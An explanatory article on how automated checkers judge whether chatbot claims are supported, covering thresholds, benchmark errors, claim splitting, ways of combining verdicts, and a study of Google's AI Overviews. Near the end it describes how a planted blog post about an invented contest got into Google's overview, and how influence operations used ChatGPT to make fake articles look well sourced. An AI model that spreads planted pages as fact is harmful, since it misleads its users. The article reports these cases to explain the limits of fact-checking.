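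Real checkers don't have equal rates on both sides, and balanced accuracy hides the difference. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model. Their balanced accuracy was almost identical, at 73.3% and 73.8%, although Astra cost 187 times as much. But Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14%. Astra was stricter in general, and also passed fewer of the supported claims. (It was running with almost no reasoning, which may have held it back.)

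The next table converts several pairs of rates into what a user would see, again assuming that 10% of claims are unsupported. The rates for Jev and Astra follow from the counts in Do Rosario and Atef, and those for GauntletScore are from Hobbs and Hinson.

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Flags per 1,000 claims | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
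|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 77% | 77% | 284 | 27% | 3.2% |
| Jev | 82% | 77% | 240 | 32% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 86% | 325 | 26% | 2.1% |
| GauntletScore, news summaries | 95% | 58% | 103 | 56% | 4.7% |
| GauntletScore, answers to experts' questions | 61% | 60% | 415 | 14% | 6.9% |

Someone who reads every flagged claim by hand would have about a third more claims to read with Astra than with Jev, but would miss about a third fewer unsupported claims. The last two rows come from the same system, so the kind of text can matter more than the choice of checker. On answers to experts' questions, a flag only raises the chance that a claim is unsupported from 10% to 14%.

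### Choosing a threshold

A checker that returns a score needs a threshold above which a claim passes. MiniCheck uses 0.5 by default, which weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. With the earlier losses of 100 for acting on a bad claim and 20 for doing without a claim, the threshold should be 0.8.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, and they often aren't. Human annotators had labelled 29% of the claims as supported among those that Jev gave about a 5% probability of support. Jev also gave a probability of 0.00 or 1.00 to 10 claims that it got wrong, and no threshold could have caught those errors. Tang and colleagues found that most checkers' scores lie near 0 or 1, so a small change to the threshold has little effect.

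Even a perfectly calibrated score stops being calibrated when the share of supported claims changes. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, 60% of the claims were supported, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If 90% of a chatbot's claims are supported, the odds are 9 to 1, six times higher. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each claim also rise sixfold, as long as supported and unsupported claims each get the same spread of scores as before. A claim with a score of 0.4 had odds of 2 to 3 in the sample and now has odds of 4 to 1, an 80% chance of being supported. A user who wants to accept claims with at least an 80% chance of being supported would therefore need a threshold of 0.4 rather than 0.8. Users can find the right threshold for their chatbot by labelling a few hundred of its claims.

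### What the benchmarks miss

A checker can do well on a benchmark without using the text. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared the macro-F1 scores of nine systems on four collections of claims. Some systems retrieved evidence before judging the claim. Others, including a simple classifier that weighed the claim's words, saw only the claim.

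| Collection | Random guessing | Words of the claim alone | Best system with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims investigated by fact-checkers) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| ClimateCheck (social media posts) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| ClimateFEVER (climate claims) | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Without seeing any evidence, the classifier beat random guessing by 6.5 to 26.7 points. On ClimateCheck it also easily beat every system that had evidence, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier had trained on each collection and the other systems mostly had not. These results show that a claim's wording can reveal its label, so a checker trained on such data might pass a plausible claim whatever the page contains. MiniCheck's paired documents guard against this because the same claim appears with both labels.

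The best system also differed between collections. SANCTUARY, which came second in a 2025 fact-checking contest, scored 0.70 on SciFact but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. Many of the errors came from the texts the systems retrieved. Retrieved evidence raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24.4 points on ClimateCheck. Replacing the retrieved texts with ones chosen by human annotators raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points on all four collections.

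Some of the labels are wrong too. Seo and colleagues had four general models judge 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. They then inspected the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and three other model judges approved of its reasoning. The label was wrong in 117 cases (6.7% of all the claims), and 159 cases (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in the other 68.

Many ambiguous cases depend on whether a reader may use background knowledge. One article called a football club "United" and the claim called it the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A reader who knows the nickname would call the claim supported, but the article alone doesn't establish it. Other cases depend on whether rounding is acceptable, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear cases but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

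Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved the large MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine checkers. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where general models disagreed with the labels, which may have favoured those models a little. The combined figure of 16% also doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because they didn't inspect the other examples and had already removed about 42% of the original examples because a language model judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify.

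The label corrections matter most in datasets with few unsupported claims. In the sample of news summaries, they reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead on the full version of that dataset, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for one of its component models. If a similar share of those 57 labels is doubtful, much of that lead is doubtful too.

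### Claims that are hard to check

Small checkers do poorly on claims that require calculation. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the correct result and half with a plausible wrong one. ThinknCheck judged 52.2% of them correctly and the large MiniCheck 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding 398 such claims and some scientific ones to ThinknCheck's training raised its score to 61.0%. The treasurer would have this problem with the claim "Our return is due by 30 September", because OSCR's page gives the deadline only as a number of months. A program that calculates the date and passes it to the checker would probably work better than a larger checker.

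Claims are harder to check against long documents than short ones. One of the decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, scored 80.2% on documents of under 200 words and 74.7% on documents of 800 words or more. The two groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length may not explain all of the drop. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on 11 datasets and found that they were biased against claims that paraphrase the source heavily or draw on distant parts of it. A model that copies its source's wording may therefore get better verdicts than one that explains the same facts in plainer language.

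Splitting a claim into parts and checking each one sometimes helps. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 news summaries that its component model got wrong, and in eight of them the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. Tang and colleagues had found no consistent gain from splitting single sentences into facts, which cost two to four times as much. Splitting probably helps more with a whole paragraph, where one wrong date is easy to miss.

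Claims that need several texts cause a different problem, because MiniCheck compares a claim with each document separately and passes it only if at least one of them supports it. In the treasurer's invented three-sentence answer, one sentence relied on two cited pages, one that mentioned the red mark on late returns and another that gave the five years. MiniCheck would probably flag that sentence even though the two pages together support it. Joining the pages into one document avoids this problem but makes the text longer.

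Small checkers are also weaker when they have to combine facts. On Hover, a collection of claims that require combining facts, the large MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 74.9, against 85.3 for the general model o1. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 training examples by following a chain of facts from one Wikipedia article to the next. Adding these examples raised the score of their own 8-billion-parameter checker from 75.6 to 81.0.

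### When the checker may answer "unknown"

Some checkers can return "unknown" or "not enough information" instead of judging a claim supported or contradicted. This verdict can mean that the text doesn't settle the claim or that the checker can't determine whether it does. A user needs another source in the first case and a closer reading of the page in the second.

An undecided result can also come from the program around the model. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 claims that a fact-checking system had left undecided. In 15 cases the judging model had not reached a verdict. In the other 18 it had, but a fixed rule overrode the verdict. A user would see "not enough information" in all 33 cases and could not tell which ones the model had decided. Other systems leave the decision to the model. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*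 (2026) answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain" without a separate formula for uncertainty.

A checker that may decline needs two scores, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) explains: its *coverage*, which is the share of claims it decides, and its error rate on those claims. Do Rosario and Atef calculated how Jev would do if it withheld its less confident verdicts:

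| Claims decided | Passed claims that are supported | Unsupported claims passed, among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 83% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 56% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

Jev becomes much more reliable, but only by leaving nearly two thirds of the claims to someone else.

Letting a model choose when to decline may achieve much less. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge possible answers to medical questions against written reasoning based on a medical database. When it had to choose true or false, it was right 95.6% of the time. When it could also answer "unknown", it did so for 3.2% of the answers and was right on 96.0% of the rest. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it would have been right on about 84% of the answers it declined. At the same losses of 100 for an error and 20 for declining,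 a 16% chance of error is too low to justify declining, so the extra option would have left the user slightly worse off.

Models also misjudge when to decline to answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarises earlier research which found that large models tend to give wrong answers when a text is insufficient, while small ones may decline or err even when it is sufficient. But larger models can also decline unnecessarily more often than smaller ones. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, judges with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters declined more of the claims that had a definite answer than a judge with 9 billion did.

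When a text has too little information to judge a claim, a model may also answer correctly from memory. Its verdict then doesn't show whether the text supports the claim. A checker that had learned Scottish charity law in training might mark "nine months" as supported by a page that never mentions a deadline, and the treasurer would have a true claim with a citation that doesn't support it.

A verdict of "unknown" is more useful when it triggers another step. In a further experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote its own reasoning about each medical question and then judged each possible answer against it. If any verdict was "unknown", a program looked up the uncertain terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and the model judged all the answers to that question again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. The lower figure counts every "unknown" as an error, so part of the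 rise comes from giving an answer where there had been none.

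## From checked claims to a verdict on the whole answer

A checker model judges one claim at a time, but the treasurer has to decide whether to use a whole answer. Long answers are often partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies and paid people to compare them with Wikipedia. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even a verdict on each sentence would not have shown which facts were supported.

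Min and colleagues therefore broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and scored the biography by the percentage of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so FActScore also automated the process. For each of the three models it tested, some version of its program came within 2 points of the average score from human checkers. The program could still be far off on a single biography, because false claims it accepted and true claims it rejected cancel out in an average. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but a small Llama model often came closer to the human average because its errors were split about equally between the two kinds.

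### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Good luck with your first year! Charities in England and Wales must send their regulator an annual return. It is due within ten months of the end of the financial year." A typical program takes five steps:

1. Choose the sentences worth checking. The first one here contains nothing to check.
2. Split the others into single claims.
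3. Restore what each claim lost in the split. "It" becomes "the annual return", and the last sentence also needs "in England and Wales" from the sentence before.
4. Check each claim against a text.
5. Combine the verdicts.

FActScore left out the third step, so it could produce a claim about "his" film credits without saying whose. It also split the whole answer into claims, which works for biographies but not for answers that contain advice or opinions. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that someone could verify, and requires each to keep the details of time and place that identify what it is about. When it splits a sentence, it also reads up to three sentences before it and one after. Human raters preferred its claims to those of SAFE, Google's earlier program, in 93% of comparisons. SAFE had produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", which raise a score because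 they are trivially true. Researchers still use VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

Selective methods leave some facts unchecked. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared splitting methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore's claims covered 56% of the verifiable details, compared with 87% for SAFE and 88% for their own method, Claimify. An answer could therefore get a perfect VeriScore with nearly half of its verifiable details unchecked. Claimify also skips any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context. A program that does this should show the user which sentences it skipped.

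### How splitting loses the condition

If the third step fails, the chatbot's last sentence becomes "The annual return is due within ten months of the end of the financial year". The original was true, but OSCR's page contradicts this version.

Suppose the chatbot had written "Charities in Scotland" instead, which would make its statement about the deadline false. A careless split produces the same claim, and a checker that searches for that claim will probably find the Charity Commission's page and pass it. No checker can tell the two answers apart from that claim alone, because the split removed the words that made one true and the other false.

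Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes a claim's verdict. They added all the missing context to each claim, searched again, and compared the two verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and search engine. In more than half of these cases, the claim passed only without its context. Some verdicts may have changed only because the second search returned different pages.

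A hand check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) looks more reassuring. Of 410 split claims, one misstated the original answer and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without context. But this kind of check would miss the problem with the claim about the ten-month deadline, because that claim makes sense on its own.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that splitting also produced claims that were vague, repeated each other or changed the original meaning. Whether splitting was worthwhile depended on the checker. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's method of splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. A strong checker can already handle a sentence with several facts, so it gains little from simpler claims. Every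 extra claim also needs its own search and adds another chance of error.

The best number of parts to split a text into also depends on its length. When Hu and colleagues joined five claims into one text, checking it whole gave an F1 score of 0.75, splitting it into three parts gave 0.86, and splitting it into nine gave 0.79. For a text with one claim, splitting it into nine parts lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.85. *ElementCheck* (2026) accordingly proposes adjusting the size of the parts to the complexity of the claim.

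Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multi-part statements that were left whole and passed on evidence that supported only some of their parts. How text is split also affects comparisons between models. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* points out that FActScore counts splitting errors against the model that wrote the text.

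### Twenty claims, one verdict

The strictest way to combine the verdicts is to reject an answer if any claim fails. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and misses 30% of false ones. An answer with 20 claims, all true, passes with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so this rule wrongly rejects about 64% of such answers. If one of the 20 claims is false, the answer passes with a probability of 0.30 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 11%.

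The likelihood ratio of a clean pass is 36% divided by 11%, or about 3.2. Nineteen of the claims are true in both answers, so their probabilities cancel out and leave 0.95/0.30. The ratio would be the same with 5 claims or 50 if the wrong answer still contained one false claim, although a clean pass becomes rarer as the number of claims grows. With two false claims the ratio rises to about 10, because the checker would have to miss both.

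A flag is much less informative than a pass here. If 10% of answers contain a false claim, a flagged answer has only a 13% chance of containing one. With the earlier losses of 100 for acting on a wrong answer and 20 for abstaining, the user would act whether or not the answer was flagged, so the check doesn't improve the decision.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the checker's errors on different claims are independent. They often won't be, because a program may check several claims against the same page. In an extreme case, the checker might wrongly flag every true claim in one answer out of 20 and none in the others. It would then flag only 5% of wholly true answers. If it misses 30% of false claims in both groups of answers, an answer with one false claim passes 28.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass hardly changes, at 3.3, but a flag becomes far more informative.

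False claims can also come in groups. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate, and suggested this is partly because one error leads to another. Several false claims should be easier to catch than one, unless the checker misses them all for the same reason. For example, if the treasurer's chatbot wrongly took ten claims from English rules and the checker reads the English regulator's page, all ten pass.

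### Rules for combining the verdicts

FActScore reports the share of claims that pass. A user could instead look only at the claims that affect their decision. The table compares these two rules with the strict one, using the same checker and 20-claim answers. It assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, that each wrong answer has one false claim, and that the user's decision depends on that claim alone. The losses are still 100 and 20.

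| Rule | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Chance of error after a fail | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any claim fails | 36% | 11% | 13% | 0 |
| Accept if at least 90% of claims pass | 92% | 81% | 22% | 0.2 |
| Judge only the claim that matters | 95% | 30% | 61% | 4.7 |

The last rule does far better because the other 19 claims can no longer cause a false alarm, but it requires someone to know which claim matters.

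The share of supported claims is useful for comparing models over many answers, but a single serious error barely changes it. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues tested this on 6,733 questions in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). For each question, they had GPT-4o write an answer, then remove the most important piece of information from one copy and falsify it in another. In one falsified answer, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original answers and 76.6% for the falsified ones.

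They then had a model label the claims that were vital to the question, and rejected an answer if any vital claim failed. This rule rejected 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals, some of which presumably contained real errors. It did worse on open-ended requests such as biographies, where it rejected 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals. Answers to these requests had about 11 vital claims each, compared with about 4 in the others, so there were more chances for one to fail.

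Hu and colleagues compromise by using the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, which is more sensitive to low scores than an ordinary average. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is about 0.91, but the harmonic mean is 0.50, exactly their threshold for acceptance. If the doubtful claim scores 0.10 instead, the harmonic mean is 0.67 and the answer passes.

Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set exact weights for claims of different importance. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the question and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. This seems reasonable for an encyclopedia article but risky for the treasurer, since a fact about Scotland could get a low weight just because most of the models described the English rules. The treasurer can do better by giving more weight to claims that would change what the charity does if they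 were wrong, such as a deadline, than to minor details, such as the colour of the mark on the register.

### A test on medical questions

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tried the whole procedure on 215 medical questions. GPT-4o answered each question using passages from medical guidelines, then split its answer into facts, with a median of seven per answer. For each fact, the program fetched seven passages and GPT-4o judged the fact true or false. It rewrote the false ones, checked them again up to three times, then revised the answer. Medical experts judged the verdicts and compared the first and final answers.

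| Questions | Number | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the program | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real patients' cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On questions not used for tuning, the program caught only about half of the false facts, but it almost never flagged a true one. Answers about real patients contained about 13 facts each. If errors are independent, an answer of that length with one false fact would pass about 48% of the time, and a wholly true one about 88%. The true answer is then only 1.8 times as likely to pass, so a doctor should take a flag seriously but shouldn't be very reassured by a pass.

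The paper's abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%. That figure comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for tuning. GPT-4o's rate was 38% on the second set of cancer questions and 25% on the patients' cases.

The most striking result is that answers improved in half of the patients' cases. Vladika and colleagues suggest that these answers had more room to improve because the guidelines didn't answer the questions directly. However, this set was judged by only one medically trained scientist, working under supervision. Four doctors, working independently and blinded, judged the second set of cancer questions, where 10% of answers improved.

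It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from checking individual facts. On a separate benchmark with automatic scoring, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer raised it to 28.3. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking scored higher than self-criticism (24.6 against 21.0). The full procedure used about ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as writing the first answer, but it lets the user trace each fact to a guideline passage, which a general revision doesn't.

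### Omissions and misleading truths

A score based on the claims in an answer doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which every statement can pass, even though it mentions her exclusion from the line of succession and never explains how she became queen.

In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, removing the key information from answers left the average FActScore almost unchanged, at 82.8%. Rejecting any answer that contains a false vital claim doesn't solve this, because the rule can't check claims that are missing. It flagged 42% of the incomplete answers, slightly fewer than the 45% of originals.

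VeriScore counts supported claims in order to penalise omissions. Its target, K, is the median number of claims in different models' answers to similar questions. The F1 score combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the number supported as a fraction of K. If K is 20, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, gets 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Ten more supported claims would raise the score to 1, even if they were trivial and the key fact was still missing.

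A better test needs a list of what the answer should contain. Wanner and colleagues had a model write such lists from source documents, and flagged any answer that lacked a vital item. On questions with a single right answer, this caught 68% of the incomplete answers but also flagged 54% of the original answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also compares answers with reference facts, and gives some facts more weight than others. For a new question, though, writing a reliable list may take as much work as answering the question.

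True statements can also mislead when they appear together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests checkers on summaries of books and television episodes, altered so that each claim is still correct but the story as a whole is false. The error can also lie in a single connecting word. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation.

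A chatbot could mislead the treasurer in the same way with three true statements: the charity's financial year ends on 31 December, charities must send their regulator an annual return, and in England and Wales the return is due within ten months of the year end. If the charity is in Dundee, the treasurer might wrongly conclude that its return is due by 31 October. To catch the mistake, the treasurer can write the conclusion as a claim, "Our Scottish charity's return is due by 31 October", and check it against OSCR's page.

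## What a passed check says about the truth

OSCR's page settles the treasurer's question because OSCR is the regulator that receives the return. Most sources have less authority over what they describe, so a claim can match its source and still be false. Measuring how often truth and support differ requires scoring the same answers for both. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, did this for The New York Times in a study of AI Overviews, Google's search summaries.

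### Correct answers with unsupported claims

The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions with reference answers, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program typed each question into Google, captured the overview, and copied the passages its links pointed to. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the reference answer, and Oumi's checker model, HallOumi++, compared each claim in the overview with the cited passages.

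Of 1,609 overviews that Google produced with Gemini 3, 91% gave the correct answer. The passages supported every claim in 630 of these correct overviews (39% of all overviews), but the other 842 (52%) had at least one unsupported claim. A reader who discarded every overview with an unsupported claim would therefore lose 57% of the correct ones.

Webb also gives figures for the 4,876 individual claims. The first two columns below are shares of all claims, and the last is calculated from them.

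| | With support | Without support | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in correct overviews | 63% | 29% | 68% |
| Claims in incorrect overviews | 4% | 4% | 50% |

Dividing 68% by 50% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which is weak evidence. A claim picked at random has a 92% chance of coming from a correct overview. That chance rises to 94% if the cited passages support the claim and falls to 88% if they don't. A reader would use the overview in both cases, given the earlier losses of 100 for acting on a wrong answer and 20 for abstaining.

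The ratio is also imprecise because Webb rounds to whole percentages. The 50% could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, and the ratio from about 1.2 to 1.6.

A bigger problem is that the ratio covers all the claims in an overview, while GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question. An overview with the wrong answer can still contain true, well-supported claims about other things. A correct one can also contain false claims, like the overview Search Engine Land mentions that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. Support for the one claim that answers the question might separate right overviews from wrong ones much better, but Webb doesn't report it separately.

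HallOumi++ also checked claims against only the cited passages, so it could have failed a claim that another part of the same page supports. This may help explain why 67% of claims passed, compared with 89% in the larger audit of Google's summaries, which checked claims against whole pages. Oumi checked its model's verdicts by hand on only 25 overviews, all of them correct, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This check can't show how well the model judges claims in incorrect overviews.

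### Google's objections

Google rejected the study. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who objected that one AI had graded another, that the benchmark was full of errors, and that the questions weren't what people search for.

Webb answers the first objection by pointing out that researchers can measure a judge's mistakes and correct for them, and that Google also uses AI judges. That is right in principle, but 25 overviews are a small sample for measuring those mistakes.

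Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint about the questions was "somewhat valid", but he defended outside tests of this kind. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so accuracy on everyday searches may be higher than 91%. But OpenAI also required each question to have a single answer that doesn't change over time, which makes SimpleQA easier than everyday searches in that respect.

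The objection about errors is harder to dismiss than Webb suggests. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google had already cleaned up part of the benchmark to make *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Webb replies that Gemini models score about the same on both versions, but the changes moved the score in opposite directions. From a set of 1,218 questions, the researchers removed 145 because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also accepted a range of answers for numbers. These steps raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then dropped 73 easy questions, which lowered it to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original benchmark. Similar scores therefore don't show that the original reference answers were sound.

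Wrong reference answers would matter most among the few overviews that GPT-5 marked incorrect. Suppose a third of the claims in that group came from overviews that were actually correct, and were supported as often as claims in other correct overviews. About 41% of the claims in the truly incorrect overviews would then be supported, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.7, which is better than 1.4 but still weak.

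Press reports also misstated one of the study's findings. The Decoder and *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the New York Times article, both reported that the share of *correct* answers with incomplete support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. In Webb's account, these are shares of *all* overviews. Among correct overviews, the shares with incomplete support are about 42% and 60%.

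The comparison uses 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both versions. With so few questions, the 19-point rise could be off by about 11 points either way, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%. A newer model can therefore be right more often while its sources support less of what it writes.

### Stable facts and facts that change

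Checks against sources work best on facts that don't change and that someone in a position to know has written down. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google replied that there was no record of his induction. It linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. The Hall of Fame decides who its members are, so a web search, a click on the citation or a decent checker model would have exposed the mistake.

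Even a stable fact may have poor sources. Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. It cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the year, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. One newspaper report from the time is better evidence than several later pages by people who weren't there.

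Facts that change are harder to check because old pages stay online. In late 2025, a data analyst in Toronto saw a news story about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when he had died. The overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about the death. A checker model that received only older articles about Hogan could have made the same mistake.

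Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how many reference answers had gone out of date in five well-known sets of test questions. They searched the web for current answers, looking only at questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched. One set still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The true shares may be somewhat lower, because human reviewers found that about a tenth of the answers from the search process didn't reflect the evidence it had retrieved.

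Giving a model an old page can make its answers worse. One of the five sets, BoolQ, comes with a passage for each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts more often than the old reference answers, by 2.7 percentage points, but with them it matched the old answers more often, by 12.2 points. An outdated answer that matches its passage would pass a check against that passage.

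### Many pages with one origin

Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if their writers got the information independently. Suppose one supporting page multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3. Three independent pages then multiply the odds by 27, which turns a 50% chance into 96%. If two of the pages copied the third, all three together multiply the odds by only 3, which turns a 50% chance into 75%.

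NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how a deception led to a chain of news reports. Russian operatives wrote in internal reports that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on an event at one school. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed to support Bandera from entering Poland.

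Someone who looked the story up would have found coverage from two continents and a politician's reaction, all of which went back to one staged event. The event did take place, so "A Peruvian school held an event that featured Bandera" would pass any check and be true. The mistake would be to conclude that the school or the Peruvian authorities had thought of it. (The operatives also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their own reports aren't fully reliable either.)

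The practical way to avoid counting one source several times is to trace each page back to where its author got the information, and to count those origins instead of the pages. ClaimCheck's demonstration reads the top three results for each query, so it could easily count one origin three times.

### Pages written to mislead

Some web pages are created to make a false statement look well sourced. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. In the Iranian campaign, the operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to help pitch and polish their articles. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

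One fake journalist posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review. But NPR cites a count of at least 21 articles that four of the invented authors published in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet.

If a chatbot cited one of these articles, the link would open, the page would be relevant, and its text could support the claim word for word. A checker model can't find the problem because it lies outside the text. Filtering by outlet would help with articles from a community section, but less with those from a publication that has editors. Some details in the articles may have been true, but a reader would have trusted them as independent reporting, which they weren't.

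Someone can plant a false page in an afternoon if nobody else has written about the subject. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot dog eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of a list of tech journalists. A day later, Google's overview ranked him first and cited his victory. Google told The New York Times that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually do. That is fair for the hot dog search, but a search about a small company or a local candidate may also turn up few competing pages, and someone has a reason to plant one.

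### Facts that nobody has published

The Iranian campaign invented journalists, including "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose biography described him as an American freelance writer. A search would have found a biography and published articles, all consistent with that claim. The evidence against it came from records about his accounts. The Straits Times reports that X's account information showed a connection through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's placed the account in Iran. OpenAI had its own records of the ChatGPT accounts but couldn't identify who was running the campaign, though it thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

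An empty search is no evidence about most private facts, such as whether a colleague posted a letter, and little evidence about facts that only an obscure page records, such as the village hall's new roof. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model was asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán. It replied that it couldn't find him in the major football databases and suggested that he might not be a professional player, but the reference answer gives his full name. Further searching usually can't settle such claims, but a person or organisation with the relevant records can.

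### Forecasts, judgements and steps of reasoning

A source can confirm that someone made a forecast, but not that the forecast will come true. The story that led the analyst in Toronto to search for Hogan's death was about a lawsuit that Hogan's wife might bring. A checker could confirm that the article mentioned a possible lawsuit, but couldn't tell from it whether she would sue. The best available evidence for a forecast is the forecaster's record and the reasons behind the forecast, and checking whether a text supports a claim doesn't assess either of them.

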